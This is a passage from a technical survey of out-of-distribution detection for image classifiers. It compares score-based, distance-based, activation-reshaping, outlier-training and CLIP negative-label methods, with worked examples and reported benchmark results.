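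Subtracting 3 from each logit in (5, 1, 0) gives (2, −2, −3), and softmax probabilities don't change when the same number is subtracted from every logit. The two images therefore have exactly the same three probabilities, so GEN cannot separate them, and changing the temperature doesn't help.

The softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Two simple scores keep it:

- Maximum logit: S(x) = maxₖ zₖ, which is 5 for (5, 1, 0) and 2 for (2, −2, −3).
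- Energy: S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is log 152.1 = 5.02 for (5, 1, 0) and log 7.57 = 2.02 for (2, −2, −3).

The energy is the negative of this log-sum-exp, so familiar images should have low energy. The log-sum-exp and the top logit are closely related scores, since the first exceeds the second by at most log C, where C is the number of classes. The top logit minus the log-sum-exp is the log of the maximum softmax probability (MSP): log p_top = z_top − log Σₖ exp(zₖ).

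The level of the logits may be informative because a large logit requires features that line up strongly with some class's weights. An okapi may match "horse" better than any other class but still only weakly. The energy score is also motivated by energy-based models, which define a density p(x) proportional to exp(−energy). Ordinary training doesn't make a classifier such a model, but if it were one, the log-sum-exp of its logits would be the log-density of the image plus a constant.

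Ordinary training does not determine the energy. Adding the same vector v to every wₖ adds v·h to every logit. This leaves the probabilities for every image unchanged, and so the training loss too, but a suitable v can change how the images rank by energy. In practice, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to shrink the average of the wₖ towards zero. The average logit is then nearly the same for every image, so a pure shift such as the one from (5, 1, 0) to (2, −2, −3), which lowers the average from 2 to −1, should rarely occur.

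Under that condition the probabilities determine the logits, and the log-sum-exp equals the average of −log pₖ over the classes, plus a constant. The probabilities (0.976, 0.012, 0.012) and (0.976, 0.0239, 0.0001) have the same MSP, but this average is 2.96 for the first and 4.32 for the second. The energy score may therefore be useful largely because it reflects how the classifier divides probability among the losing classes, which GEN also measures.

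### Far from every class, yet confidently classified

A score based on logits can also miss an input that is nothing like the training data. Suppose the features have two dimensions and there are two equally common classes. Each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 in every direction, with mean (2, 0) for class A and (−2, 0) for class B. The ideal classifier then has the logits z_A = 2h₁ − 2 and z_B = −2h₁ − 2, where h₁ is the first coordinate.

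| Features | Logits (A, B) | Top probability | Log-sum-exp | Squared distance to nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the mean of A | 2, −6 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | 18, −22 | 1.0000 | 18.00 | 64 |
| (2, 9) | 2, −6 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 81 |
| (0, 0), halfway between | −2, −2 | 0.5 | −1.31 | 4 |

About 95% of the points in a class have a squared distance below 6 from its mean, so a distance detector with that threshold flags (10, 0) and (2, 9), while MSP accepts both. The point (10, 0) lies deep inside A's decision region, and all the logit scores rate it as more familiar than A's mean. The point (2, 9) has the same logits as that mean, so no function of the logits can separate them. MSP flags the halfway point because the classifier's probability is split between classes, but the distance detector accepts it because it lies within the normal spread of a class.

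Expanding the squared distance dₖ from h to the mean of class k gives −½dₖ = zₖ − ½‖h‖². The term ½‖h‖² is the same for both classes, so the softmax would cancel it and it doesn't affect which class is more probable. But it does affect how probable the features are overall. Their log-density is the log-sum-exp minus ½‖h‖², plus a constant, which gives 18 − 50 = −32 at (10, 0) and 2 − 2 = 0 at the mean of A. The energy score leaves out ½‖h‖², so it doesn't reflect the low density at (10, 0).

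### Mahalanobis distance

Real features spread more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis detector, also from 2018, allows for this with a covariance matrix Σ:

S(x) = −minₖ dₖ(h), where dₖ(h) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ).

Here μₖ is the average of the training features of class k, and Σ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, pooled over all classes. A deviation of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 2 counts as much as a deviation of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ, the log-density of h under class k is −½dₖ plus a constant that doesn't depend on h.

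That assumption often fails. For example, feature vectors from familiar images of one class can differ greatly in length, and a single covariance matrix describes such data poorly. Mahalanobis++, from 2025, divides each feature vector by its length, so that ĥ = h/‖h‖, before estimating the means and covariance and scoring new images. This division loses information about length. In the two-dimensional example, (10, 0) becomes (1, 0), which points in the same direction as A's mean, so the detector accepts it. Whether normalization improves detection depends on how much feature length varies for reasons unrelated to novelty.

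The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a background distance:

S(x) = −(minₖ dₖ(h) − d₀(h)),

where d₀ is the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features together. As with the likelihood ratio for generative models, the aim is to cancel deviations that say little about class membership. Researchers also combine it with unit-length features.

### Nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour detector makes no assumption about the shape of a class. It stores the unit-length features of the training images and computes

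S(x) = −‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖,

where k is a chosen number and ĥ₍ₖ₎ is the kth closest stored vector. An oddly shaped or scattered class causes no difficulty as long as some of its members lie nearby. Using the kth neighbour in place of the closest one makes the score less sensitive to a single stray training image.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group the training images of each class into clusters and record the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. These ranges define a box for each cluster. A simple version of their score counts how many of a new image's values fall outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class. A more reliable version averages this count over all classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

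### Reshaping the activations

A third family of methods changes the features, recomputes the logits and then usually applies the energy score. In many convolutional networks, unfamiliar images produce a few unusually large activations (the individual numbers in h), and these alone can raise a logit.

If a class's weights are all 1 and its constant is 0, two images with the activations (4, 3, 2, 1) and (7, 1, 1, 1) both have a logit of 10 for that class.

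ReAct replaces each activation hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where the cap c is a high percentile of the activations on familiar images. If the logit is the sum of the activations and c = 4, the logit stays at 10 for activations (4, 3, 2, 1) but drops from 10 to 7 for (7, 1, 1, 1).

SCALE multiplies all the activations by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of all of them and s₂ is the sum of the largest ones, often the top 15%. If s₂ is the sum of the top half in this small example, the factor is exp(10/7) = 4.17 for (4, 3, 2, 1) and exp(10/8) = 3.49 for (7, 1, 1, 1), so the logits become 41.7 and 34.9. An earlier method, ASH, removes the weak activations. One version, ASH-S, multiplies the remaining ones by the same factor, which gives logits of 29.2 and 27.9.

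All three lower the score of the image with one dominant activation relative to the score of the other image. This helps only if unfamiliar images have more uneven activations than familiar ones, which depends on the network.

### ViM

In the two-dimensional example, changing the second coordinate did not change the logits. The same can happen in large networks. A ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 2,048 features, so the features can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit.

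ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, adds a score for unusual movement of this kind. It finds the subspace in which the training features vary most, and measures how far a new feature vector lies outside it. If r is the length of that leftover part, ViM treats αr as the logit of an extra, "unknown" class and uses its softmax probability as a novelty score:

N(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σₖ exp(zₖ)).

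The constant α makes the average virtual logit on the training data equal to the average top logit.

In the example, the features vary most along the first coordinate, so r is the absolute value of the second, and α is about 2.5. At (2, 9) the virtual logit is about 23 against real logits of 2 and −6, so ViM flags the point, which the energy score misses. At (10, 0) r is zero and the real logit is 18, so ViM wrongly accepts the point with high confidence, as the energy score does.

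### What each detector needs

| Detector | What it reads | What it stores | Constants to choose | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, maximum logit, energy | Logits | Nothing | None | Negligible |
| GEN | Logits | Nothing | γ, number of classes | Negligible |
| ODIN | Logits, gradient | Nothing | T, ε | One backward and one forward pass |
| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | Features | Class means, covariance | None | A distance to each class mean |
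| k-nearest neighbours | Features | A bank of training features | k | A search of the bank |
| ReAct | Features, final layer | The cap | Percentile | Final layer again |
| ASH, SCALE | Features, final layer | Nothing | Percentage | Sorting, final layer again |
| ViM | Features, logits | A subspace, α | Size of the subspace | A projection |

Every detector, even MSP, also needs some held-out familiar images to set its threshold.

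Detectors need very different amounts of storage. A full bank of ResNet-50 features for ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images takes about 10.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the means and covariance matrix of the Mahalanobis detector take about 25 megabytes. The bank must also be updated when the training data change.

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, timed several detectors on one graphics processor, including the network's own running time. With a ResNet-50, GEN took 0.59 milliseconds per image, AdaSCALE (a version of SCALE that uses gradients) took 2.50, and relative Mahalanobis with unit-length features took 64.66. The gap was smaller with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches and has only 768 features. GEN took 2.20 milliseconds and relative Mahalanobis took 14.19.

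They attribute the slowness to computation that grows as CD², where D is the number of features. For ImageNet and a ResNet-50, this comes to 4.2 billion multiplications. Much of this is avoidable because all classes share one covariance matrix, Σ. Lee and Kang multiply the features by Σ^(−1/2) once, after which each Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance. That takes about 6 million multiplications per image, so the 65 milliseconds are probably due more to the implementation than to the method.

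A less visible drawback is that someone has to choose the constants without knowing which unknown images will turn up. Pasarkar and Dieng chose them using images of random noise as stand-ins, and concede that these may not represent what a deployed system encounters.

### Does any detector lead?

The reshaping methods built their reputation on ResNets. On far OOD images with an ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH reached an AUROC of 95.7% and SCALE 96.5%, well above MSP's 85.2%. The comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues shows how badly such a result can transfer to another network. These are AUROCs in percent for classifiers trained on ImageNet:

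| Detector | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT-B/16, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 | 86.0 | 76.0 | 73.5 |
| ASH | 95.7 | 51.6 | 78.2 | 53.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3 | 92.6 | 55.4 | 79.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 90.8 | 71.1 | 74.1 |
| ViM | 92.7 | 92.8 | 72.1 | 77.0 |

ASH drops from the best in this table to little better than guessing, while the original Mahalanobis detector rises from last place to near the top. Pasarkar and Dieng note that the argument for SCALE depends on average activations being higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which may not hold for transformers. Negative features are probably another, simpler problem. A ResNet's final features are never negative, but a transformer's often are, and a ratio of sums such as s₁/s₂ can then take almost any value.

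Lee and Kang ran detectors on eleven ImageNet classifiers and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives average AUROCs in percent. An asterisk marks detectors whose constants Lee and Kang deliberately tuned to the test data, an advantage no real user would have.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.0 | 76.0 |
| Maximum logit | 80.8 | 77.4 |
| Energy | 75.8 | 77.5 |
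| GEN* | 86.0 | 77.8 |
| ReAct* | 82.2 | 78.4 |
| k-nearest neighbours* | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| ViM* | 85.5 | 79.3 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.3 | 79.3 |
| VarRatio | 89.1 | 80.7 |

Energy does worse than MSP on ImageNet, despite keeping information that the softmax discards. Its average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% depending on the classifier, so it is risky to use without testing it first. GEN does much better using only probabilities. Its tuned constants may explain some of this, but GEN also beat MSP by 85.4% to 81.7% in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison, which used only noise for tuning. The overall level of the logits therefore seems a less dependable signal than the worked example might suggest.

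Mahalanobis++ outperforms the established detectors on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, it is practically tied with ViM and k-nearest neighbours, but scores lower than MSP on near OOD images (75.4% against 78.1%).

Lee and Kang's VarRatio score is log minₖ dₖ − log Varₖ dₖ, and a high value means the image is unfamiliar. It rates an image as familiar if the image lies close to one class and its distances to the classes differ widely. VarRatio needs no tuned constant and beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of the 17 networks. Pasarkar and Dieng's Vendi Novelty Score measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training features. It comes first in their ImageNet comparison with 88.5%, ahead of relative Mahalanobis with unit-length features at 86.8%. Yahiaoui and colleagues' box method does best on near OOD images with both of their transformers. All these results come from the detectors' inventors,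 so they are moderate evidence at most until others have compared the detectors side by side.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors, without proposing a new one, on eight classifiers with an especially hard set of near OOD images. A member of the Mahalanobis family with unit-length features had the lowest FPR@95 on six of the eight classifiers. ViM was best on one of the remaining two, and NAC, a score based on patterns of neuron activation, was best on the other. Switching to unit-length features helped much more on some classifiers than on others. On a classifier built on DINOv3, a very large pretrained network, the original Mahalanobis detector accepted 93.0% of the unknown images, Mahalanobis++ 74.8%, and its relative version 64.4%. On a ViT-B/16, the original and Mahalanobis++ were almost equal, at 69.2% and 69.0%.

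No detector is best on every network, but Mahalanobis distance on unit-length features, especially in its relative form, is the safest established choice for ImageNet classifiers. The improvement over MSP, the oldest baseline, can be modest. On EVA02-L, the most accurate classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best detectors accepted 65.0% of the unknown images as known, compared with 70.5% for MSP.

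## Do outlier training and large pretrained models help?

The detectors in the previous section relied on classifiers trained only to tell known classes apart. On the hardest tests, even good detectors accepted well over half of the unknown images as known. One possible remedy is to include some unknown images in the classifier's training data. Another is to start from a model pretrained on far more than the known classes.

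### Training on outliers

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) introduced the standard way to train on unknown images. Besides labelled images of the K known classes, the classifier receives a collection of outliers, which must not overlap with the unknown images in the test. Training then minimises

E[−log p_y(x)] + α E[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)],

where x is a known image with label y, x′ is an outlier, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers minimise. The second is also a cross-entropy, but its target is uniform, with a probability of 1/K for every class.

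Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an outlier 91% probability for "horse" and 1% for each of the other nine classes. The second term is then 4.15. Its minimum is log 10 = 2.30, which it reaches when every class gets 10%. Training therefore lowers the logit for "horse" and raises the other nine. The detector can still be MSP at test time, because an unknown image that resembles the outliers should now get a low top probability.

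The 2018 paper reports that what the network learns this way carries over to kinds of outliers that were not in its training data. Someone still has to scrape, curate or download the training outliers, as Salehi and colleagues point out, and decide what they should look like.

A more direct approach adds a "none of these" class and trains the classifier to assign outliers to it. The classifier then no longer has to divide all of its probability for an okapi image among the ten listed animals.

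Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, compared both approaches using ResNet-18 classifiers and OpenOOD, a standard collection of datasets and test rules. For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 597 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. For ImageNet-200, which has 200 of the ImageNet classes, the other 800 classes supplied the outliers. The comparison also includes LogitNorm, which uses no outliers. It scales every logit vector to the same length during training, so the classifier can't reduce its loss just by making all its logits larger. These are average AUROCs in percent:

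| Training | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 96.7 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 | 88.2 |
| Extra class | 94.8 | 96.7 | 88.9 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 89.8 |
| AOE | 95.6 | 97.0 | 88.3 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 89.2 |

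Outlier exposure helps a lot on CIFAR, especially with near OOD images. But the training outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies part of the near OOD test for both CIFAR classifiers. Although the classes don't overlap, the shared source probably makes those test images easier to recognise as outliers. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure improves near OOD detection by only about one point and lowers far OOD AUROC compared with ordinary training. The far OOD FPR@95 hardly changes (35.2% against 35.4%), while LogitNorm reduces it to 25.3% without any outliers.

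### Softer targets

Wan and colleagues' own method, AOE (adaptive confidence outlier exposure), replaces the uniform target. They argue that a uniform target discards useful information, since a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat. AOE computes its target from the classifier's logits z, as softmax(z/T). Suppose an outlier's logits for truck, dog and cat are (4, 1, 0), which give probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2%. At T = 4, the target becomes 54%, 26% and 20%, which is much less confident but still gives truck the highest probability. As T grows, the target approaches the uniform one. AOE learns T during training, between 1 and 10. One loss term pulls the target towards the uniform distribution, and another pulls the classifier's prediction towards the target.

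The theoretical case for this is weaker than the results. Wan and colleagues derive an upper bound on the average gap between ID and OOD scores, and show that flattening the outlier predictions too far can lower this bound. But a lower upper bound does not mean that the gap itself is smaller. With MSP and fixed scores for ID images, the gap is widest when every outlier gets a uniform prediction. Any benefit must therefore come from the effect of softer targets on ID images or on new kinds of outliers.

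AOE improves on outlier exposure in most columns of the table. The biggest change is on far OOD images for CIFAR-100, where the abstract reports a 9.1-point reduction in FPR@95. That figure comes from one of the method's two versions, and the abstract's figure for near OOD images comes from the other. With the version in the table, the reduction is 8.7 points. Learning the temperature may not matter much for the average, because FPR@95 on the same test was 46.1% with a learned temperature and 46.3% with T fixed at 4.5. Results varied more between training runs with the fixed temperature. On far OOD images for ImageNet-200, AOE still has a lower AUROC than ordinary training with MSP.

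### What outliers cost

Li and colleagues tested how outlier exposure affects classification accuracy under covariate shift. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one in the ordinary way and one with outlier exposure, using the Tiny ImageNet outliers and α = 0.5. They measured accuracy on images of the same classes from two other collections, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and motion blur. Averaged over three runs, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10%.

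In terms of the earlier example, the network got better at flagging the okapi and worse at naming the foggy horse. A plausible explanation is that the outliers cover a wide range of images, and the network learns to spread its probability across the ten classes whenever a picture looks unusual. Fog makes a horse look unusual, and once the probabilities are nearly equal, a small disturbance can give the wrong class the highest one.

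The damage to accuracy on ordinary test images is less clear. Li and colleagues describe it as significant, but Wan and colleagues measured a drop only from 95.1% to 94.6% on CIFAR-10. So someone who tests only on clean images could miss most of the harm. Li and colleagues tested one small network with one set of outliers, and a large pretrained classifier might lose less. In their experiment, outlier exposure improved detection of most unknown datasets but not of MNIST's handwritten digits, which look nothing like the Tiny ImageNet photographs.

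They tested the extra class in a much smaller experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, plus an OOD class of cups and skyscrapers. The remaining CIFAR-100 classes served as unknowns. The network assigned bottles and cans to the OOD class, because they resemble cups, but could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, because they are closer to porcupines.

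This experiment used only two classes of outliers, so it shows how the extra class can fail but not how often it fails in practice. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, which used hundreds of outlier classes, the extra class did about as well as outlier exposure, and often slightly better. The two results are consistent if performance depends on whether the outliers cover the kinds of unknown images that will turn up. It may be possible to collect such outliers for a factory camera, but Li and colleagues give driving as a case where this is unrealistic, because the unknowns are different each time.

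### Other training objectives

If outliers are hard to choose, changing how the network learns the known classes might help instead. Lu and colleagues describe several such methods besides LogitNorm. CIDER gives each class a prototype, a typical feature vector, and trains the network to keep images close to their own prototype and the prototypes far apart in angle. The idea is that compact classes leave more empty space where an okapi's features might fall, though the training doesn't guarantee that they will. VOS generates artificial outliers from unlikely regions of the feature space, so it needs no outlier photographs.

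Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, tested whether more general objectives have this effect. They trained ResNet-18 networks on three datasets with four objectives, five times each:

- Cross-entropy is the ordinary objective.
- Prototype loss turns the distances from an image's features to the class prototypes into class probabilities, and adds a penalty for distance from the correct prototype.
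- Triplet loss compares an image a with an image p of the same class and an image n of another class. It equals max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1), where D is the squared distance between features, so it is zero once n is farther away than p by at least 1.
- Average precision loss trains the network to rank the images of each class above all others.

They report these average AUROCs in percent:

| Objective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
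|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 | 91.0 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 83.5 | 91.2 |
| Prototype | 87.9 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 | 89.7 |
| Triplet | 88.9 | 92.3 | 77.0 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 84.7 |
| Average precision | 88.8 | 92.3 | 79.3 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 90.5 |

Triplet loss and average precision loss have a small advantage with ten classes, but with 200 classes cross-entropy is best on both kinds of unknown image and triplet loss does much worse. Triplet loss is also less accurate at classification with 200 classes, at 68.1% against 86.7% for cross-entropy. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to form when there are many classes.

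As Genç and colleagues acknowledge, the table compares combinations of an objective and a detection score. They scored the triplet networks by the distance to the nearest training image, and the others by the top probability or by how evenly the network spread its probabilities. The table therefore doesn't show whether triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 because of its features or its score. They also used separate OOD images to choose the score for cross-entropy and prototype loss, which gave those two a small advantage over the other two. Still, the experiment gives little reason to replace cross-entropy with any of the other three objectives. LogitNorm's results in the earlier table support a more limited conclusion, since it improved far OOD detection on all three datasets but worsened near OOD detection on two of them.

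### Detection with class names

Vision-language models make it possible to describe unknown classes in words. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which map their inputs to vectors of the same dimension. Training moves each image's vector closer to its caption's vector and away from those of other captions. CLIP assigns an image to the class name whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image vector, so it needs no training images of the ten animals.

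The simplest detector for CLIP, called MCM, applies the idea of MSP to these similarities. If cₖ is the cosine similarity between the image and the name of class k, the score is

S(x) = maxₖ exp(cₖ/τ) / Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ),

where τ is a temperature and the sum covers only the names of the ID classes. The detector therefore compares an okapi with "horse", "cow" and the other known animals, and never with "okapi" or anything else that would describe it better.

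Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, added the missing comparisons. Their method, NegLabel, uses a long list of negative labels, which are words that do not name any ID class. Its score is the share of the total that goes to the ID names:

S(x) = Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ) / (Σₖ exp(cₖ/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ)),

where nⱼ is the similarity between the image and negative label j. CLIP's similarities vary little, with typical values of about 0.3 for an image and a matching text and 0.1 for a mismatch. NegLabel therefore uses τ = 0.01, so that an increase of 0.01 in similarity multiplies a term by 2.7.

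Here is an invented example with three ID names and three negative labels:

| Word | Similarity to a horse photo | Similarity to an okapi photo |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| cow | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| striped (negative) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| rainforest (negative) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| typewriter (negative) | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The okapi's similarities to the three ID names are all 0.04 lower than the horse's. Subtracting the same amount from every similarity doesn't change a softmax, so MCM gives both pictures the same score at any temperature (0.997 at τ = 0.01). NegLabel gives the horse a score above 0.9999. For the okapi, with every term divided by exp(20) to keep the numbers small, the ID names add up to 54.6 + 0.1 + 0.02 = 54.8 and the negative labels to 148.4 + 20.1 + 0.00005 = 168.5. The okapi's score is therefore 54.8/223.3 = 0.25, and almost any sensible threshold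 separates the two pictures.

### Choosing the negative labels

Jiang and colleagues take their candidates from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet, a large lexical database. They measure how far each word's text vector is from the vectors of the ID names and keep the 10,000 farthest words. They split these into 100 groups, calculate a score for each group and average the scores. Since each group score lies between 0 and 1, a negative label that happens to match a horse photo can lower the final score by at most 0.01.

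The explanation given for using so many negative labels treats each one as a separate test. Suppose an ID image matches each label with a probability of 1% and an OOD image with a probability of 2%. With 100 labels, the expected match counts are 1 and 2, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the expected counts are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so they hardly overlap. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and equally informative, which isn't true of real words. On ImageNet, the AUROC rose from 91.6% with 1,000 labels to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000, as the extra labels came closer in meaning to the ID names.

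With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, NegLabel reduced the average FPR@95 on four far OOD datasets from MCM's 43.9% to 25.4%. Energy, applied to CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, had an average of 39.9%. NegLabel's improvement varied greatly between datasets. On iNaturalist the FPR@95 fell from 32.2% to 1.9%, probably because WordNet has many names for plants and animals, but on textures it fell only from 58.5% to 43.6%. Even 10,000 randomly chosen words did better than MCM, with an FPR@95 of 34.7%, so much of the benefit comes from having alternatives of any kind.

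The selection rule may work poorly for near-OOD images. For example, it may well discard "okapi", the one word that would identify an okapi, because it is close in meaning to "horse". The detector would then depend on looser matches such as "striped". When Jiang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as ID and ten others as OOD, NegLabel accepted 40.2% of the OOD images as ID, compared with 60.0% for MCM. *NegAS* (2026), which applies negative labels to object detection, uses a language model to propose the candidates but also favors those least similar to the ID names.

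Another advantage of NegLabel over MCM is that it adds up the similarities to all the ID names, so its score doesn't suffer when CLIP matches a picture equally well to two known dog breeds. MCM's score falls in that case, even though the picture is clearly ID. Jiang and colleagues found that adding up the similarities also made NegLabel more robust when the ID images came from altered versions of ImageNet. Li and colleagues found the opposite for classifiers trained with outlier exposure, but they measured classification accuracy rather than detection.

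### Unknown to the list or to the model

NegLabel works on an okapi because CLIP has probably learned what okapis, stripes and rainforests look like, so "unseen" is an odd description of the okapi. It still counts as OOD under the list-based definition that Miyai and colleagues use. Under that definition, whether a picture belongs to a listed class is a separate question from whether the model was trained on such pictures, though the two used to go together.

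The okapi isn't on the user's list, but CLIP's training data probably included it. A machine invented after CLIP was trained is in neither. If the user adds a newly discovered beetle to the list, the beetle may still be missing from the training data, and NegLabel could flag its pictures because some negative label fits them better than the beetle's name. Someone sorting photographs only needs to know whether an image belongs to a class on the list. Others may want a warning when an image is unlike what the model was trained on, and a good score on the usual tests doesn't show that a detector can provide it.

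*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) introduced the term PT-OOD for images outside the listed classes that resemble the pretraining data. This resemblance could make the images easier or harder to detect. A network that already has features for okapis can separate them from horses more easily, but a detector that measures familiarity might accept okapis because they are familiar.

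Li and colleagues have evidence that pretraining on the source of the OOD images can help detection a great deal. They tested MSP on 54 classifiers, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. One OOD set, ImageNet-OOD, was drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more classes. Up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 75%, more accurate classifiers were generally better detectors. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied the OOD images, had a much higher AUROC than other networks with nearly the same accuracy.

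These networks would be better at rejecting such images in use, so the result has some value. But it is weak evidence of how well they reject classes that were absent from pretraining. Testing that requires classes known to be missing from the pretraining data, which is hard to establish for images collected from the internet.

### Larger backbones

Large self-supervised networks such as DINOv2 learn general image features without class labels, and a classifier can then use those features. Li and colleagues compared the largest version of DINOv2, ViT-G/14, with smaller networks on ImageNet-OOD. MSP accepted 77.4% of the unknown images with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with DINOv2. With the maximum logit, the figure fell from 80.4% to 44.8%. DINOv2 was trained on internet-scale data, so some of this improvement may come from images of the "unknown" classes in that data.

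The improvement is large, but the detector still accepts 45% of unknown images. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on features of both ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with the DINOv2 features, it ranked more than 5% of the pairs wrongly, and the gap between this classifier and the best ordinary detector remained large as the networks grew. The Fi-ImageNet-1k results in the previous section show that the newer DINOv3 has not removed the difficulty either.

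Multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, can also be used for OOD detection. In 2024, Miyai and colleagues described this use as being at an early stage, and *Vision Also You Need* (2026) belongs to this line of work. A user could ask such a model whether a picture shows any of the ten animals. As with NegLabel, a correct "no" for the okapi would mostly depend on the model recognising it as something else. A plain yes or no also fixes a single balance between missed unknowns and rejected knowns, so calculating an AUROC requires a graded score, such as the probability the model gives to the word "yes".

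## How is the ID/OOD split drawn, and what do the scores measure?

The scores in the previous two sections depend heavily on which unknown images the test contains. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that, with the classifier EVA02-L and the same ID images each time, Mahalanobis++ accepts 5.8% of the unknown images in OpenImage-O, 16.9% of those in NINCO and 65.0% of those in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

### Two ways to build a test

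The easier way is to treat one whole dataset as ID and take the OOD images from other datasets that should share no classes with it. For an ImageNet classifier, the OOD images might be patterned surfaces from Textures or plants from iNaturalist. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the test suite used in the previous section, describes this as the common practice in OOD detection.

The other way, usual in open-set recognition, is to hold out some classes of a single dataset as unknowns, as in the earlier MNIST examples. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) also uses a version that combines two datasets, training the classifier on four CIFAR-10 classes and using 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknowns.

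Pairing an ID dataset with separate OOD datasets requires less training than holding out classes, because one trained classifier can be tested on any number of OOD datasets, while each new set of held-out classes requires training another classifier. But two datasets usually differ in more than their classes. A Textures image differs from an ImageNet photograph in subject, framing and source, and a detector may respond to any of these. Held-out classes come from the same source as the known ones, so the detector has to rely much more on what the image shows.

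The usual 1,000 ImageNet classes, known as ImageNet-1K, are a small part of ImageNet-21K, so testers can take unknown classes from the larger collection without retraining a model. One such set, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 classes.

### OpenOOD v1.5

For years, researchers chose their own datasets and often tuned their detectors on the test images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set out standard tests to stop this:

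| ID classes | Near OOD | Far OOD | Images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Other OpenImage-O images |

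The suite removes some overlaps between datasets, including 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that share classes with CIFAR. It also keeps the classes of any training outliers separate from the OOD test classes. The first version did not always separate them, and Zhang and colleagues admit that this turned the task into ordinary classification of known categories.

"Near" and "far" mean different things in different rows. For CIFAR, the grouping is by content. Near images show objects, as CIFAR images do, while far images show digits, patterns or scenes. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to group this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped its OOD datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near OOD images because those images were labelled near for being harder to detect.

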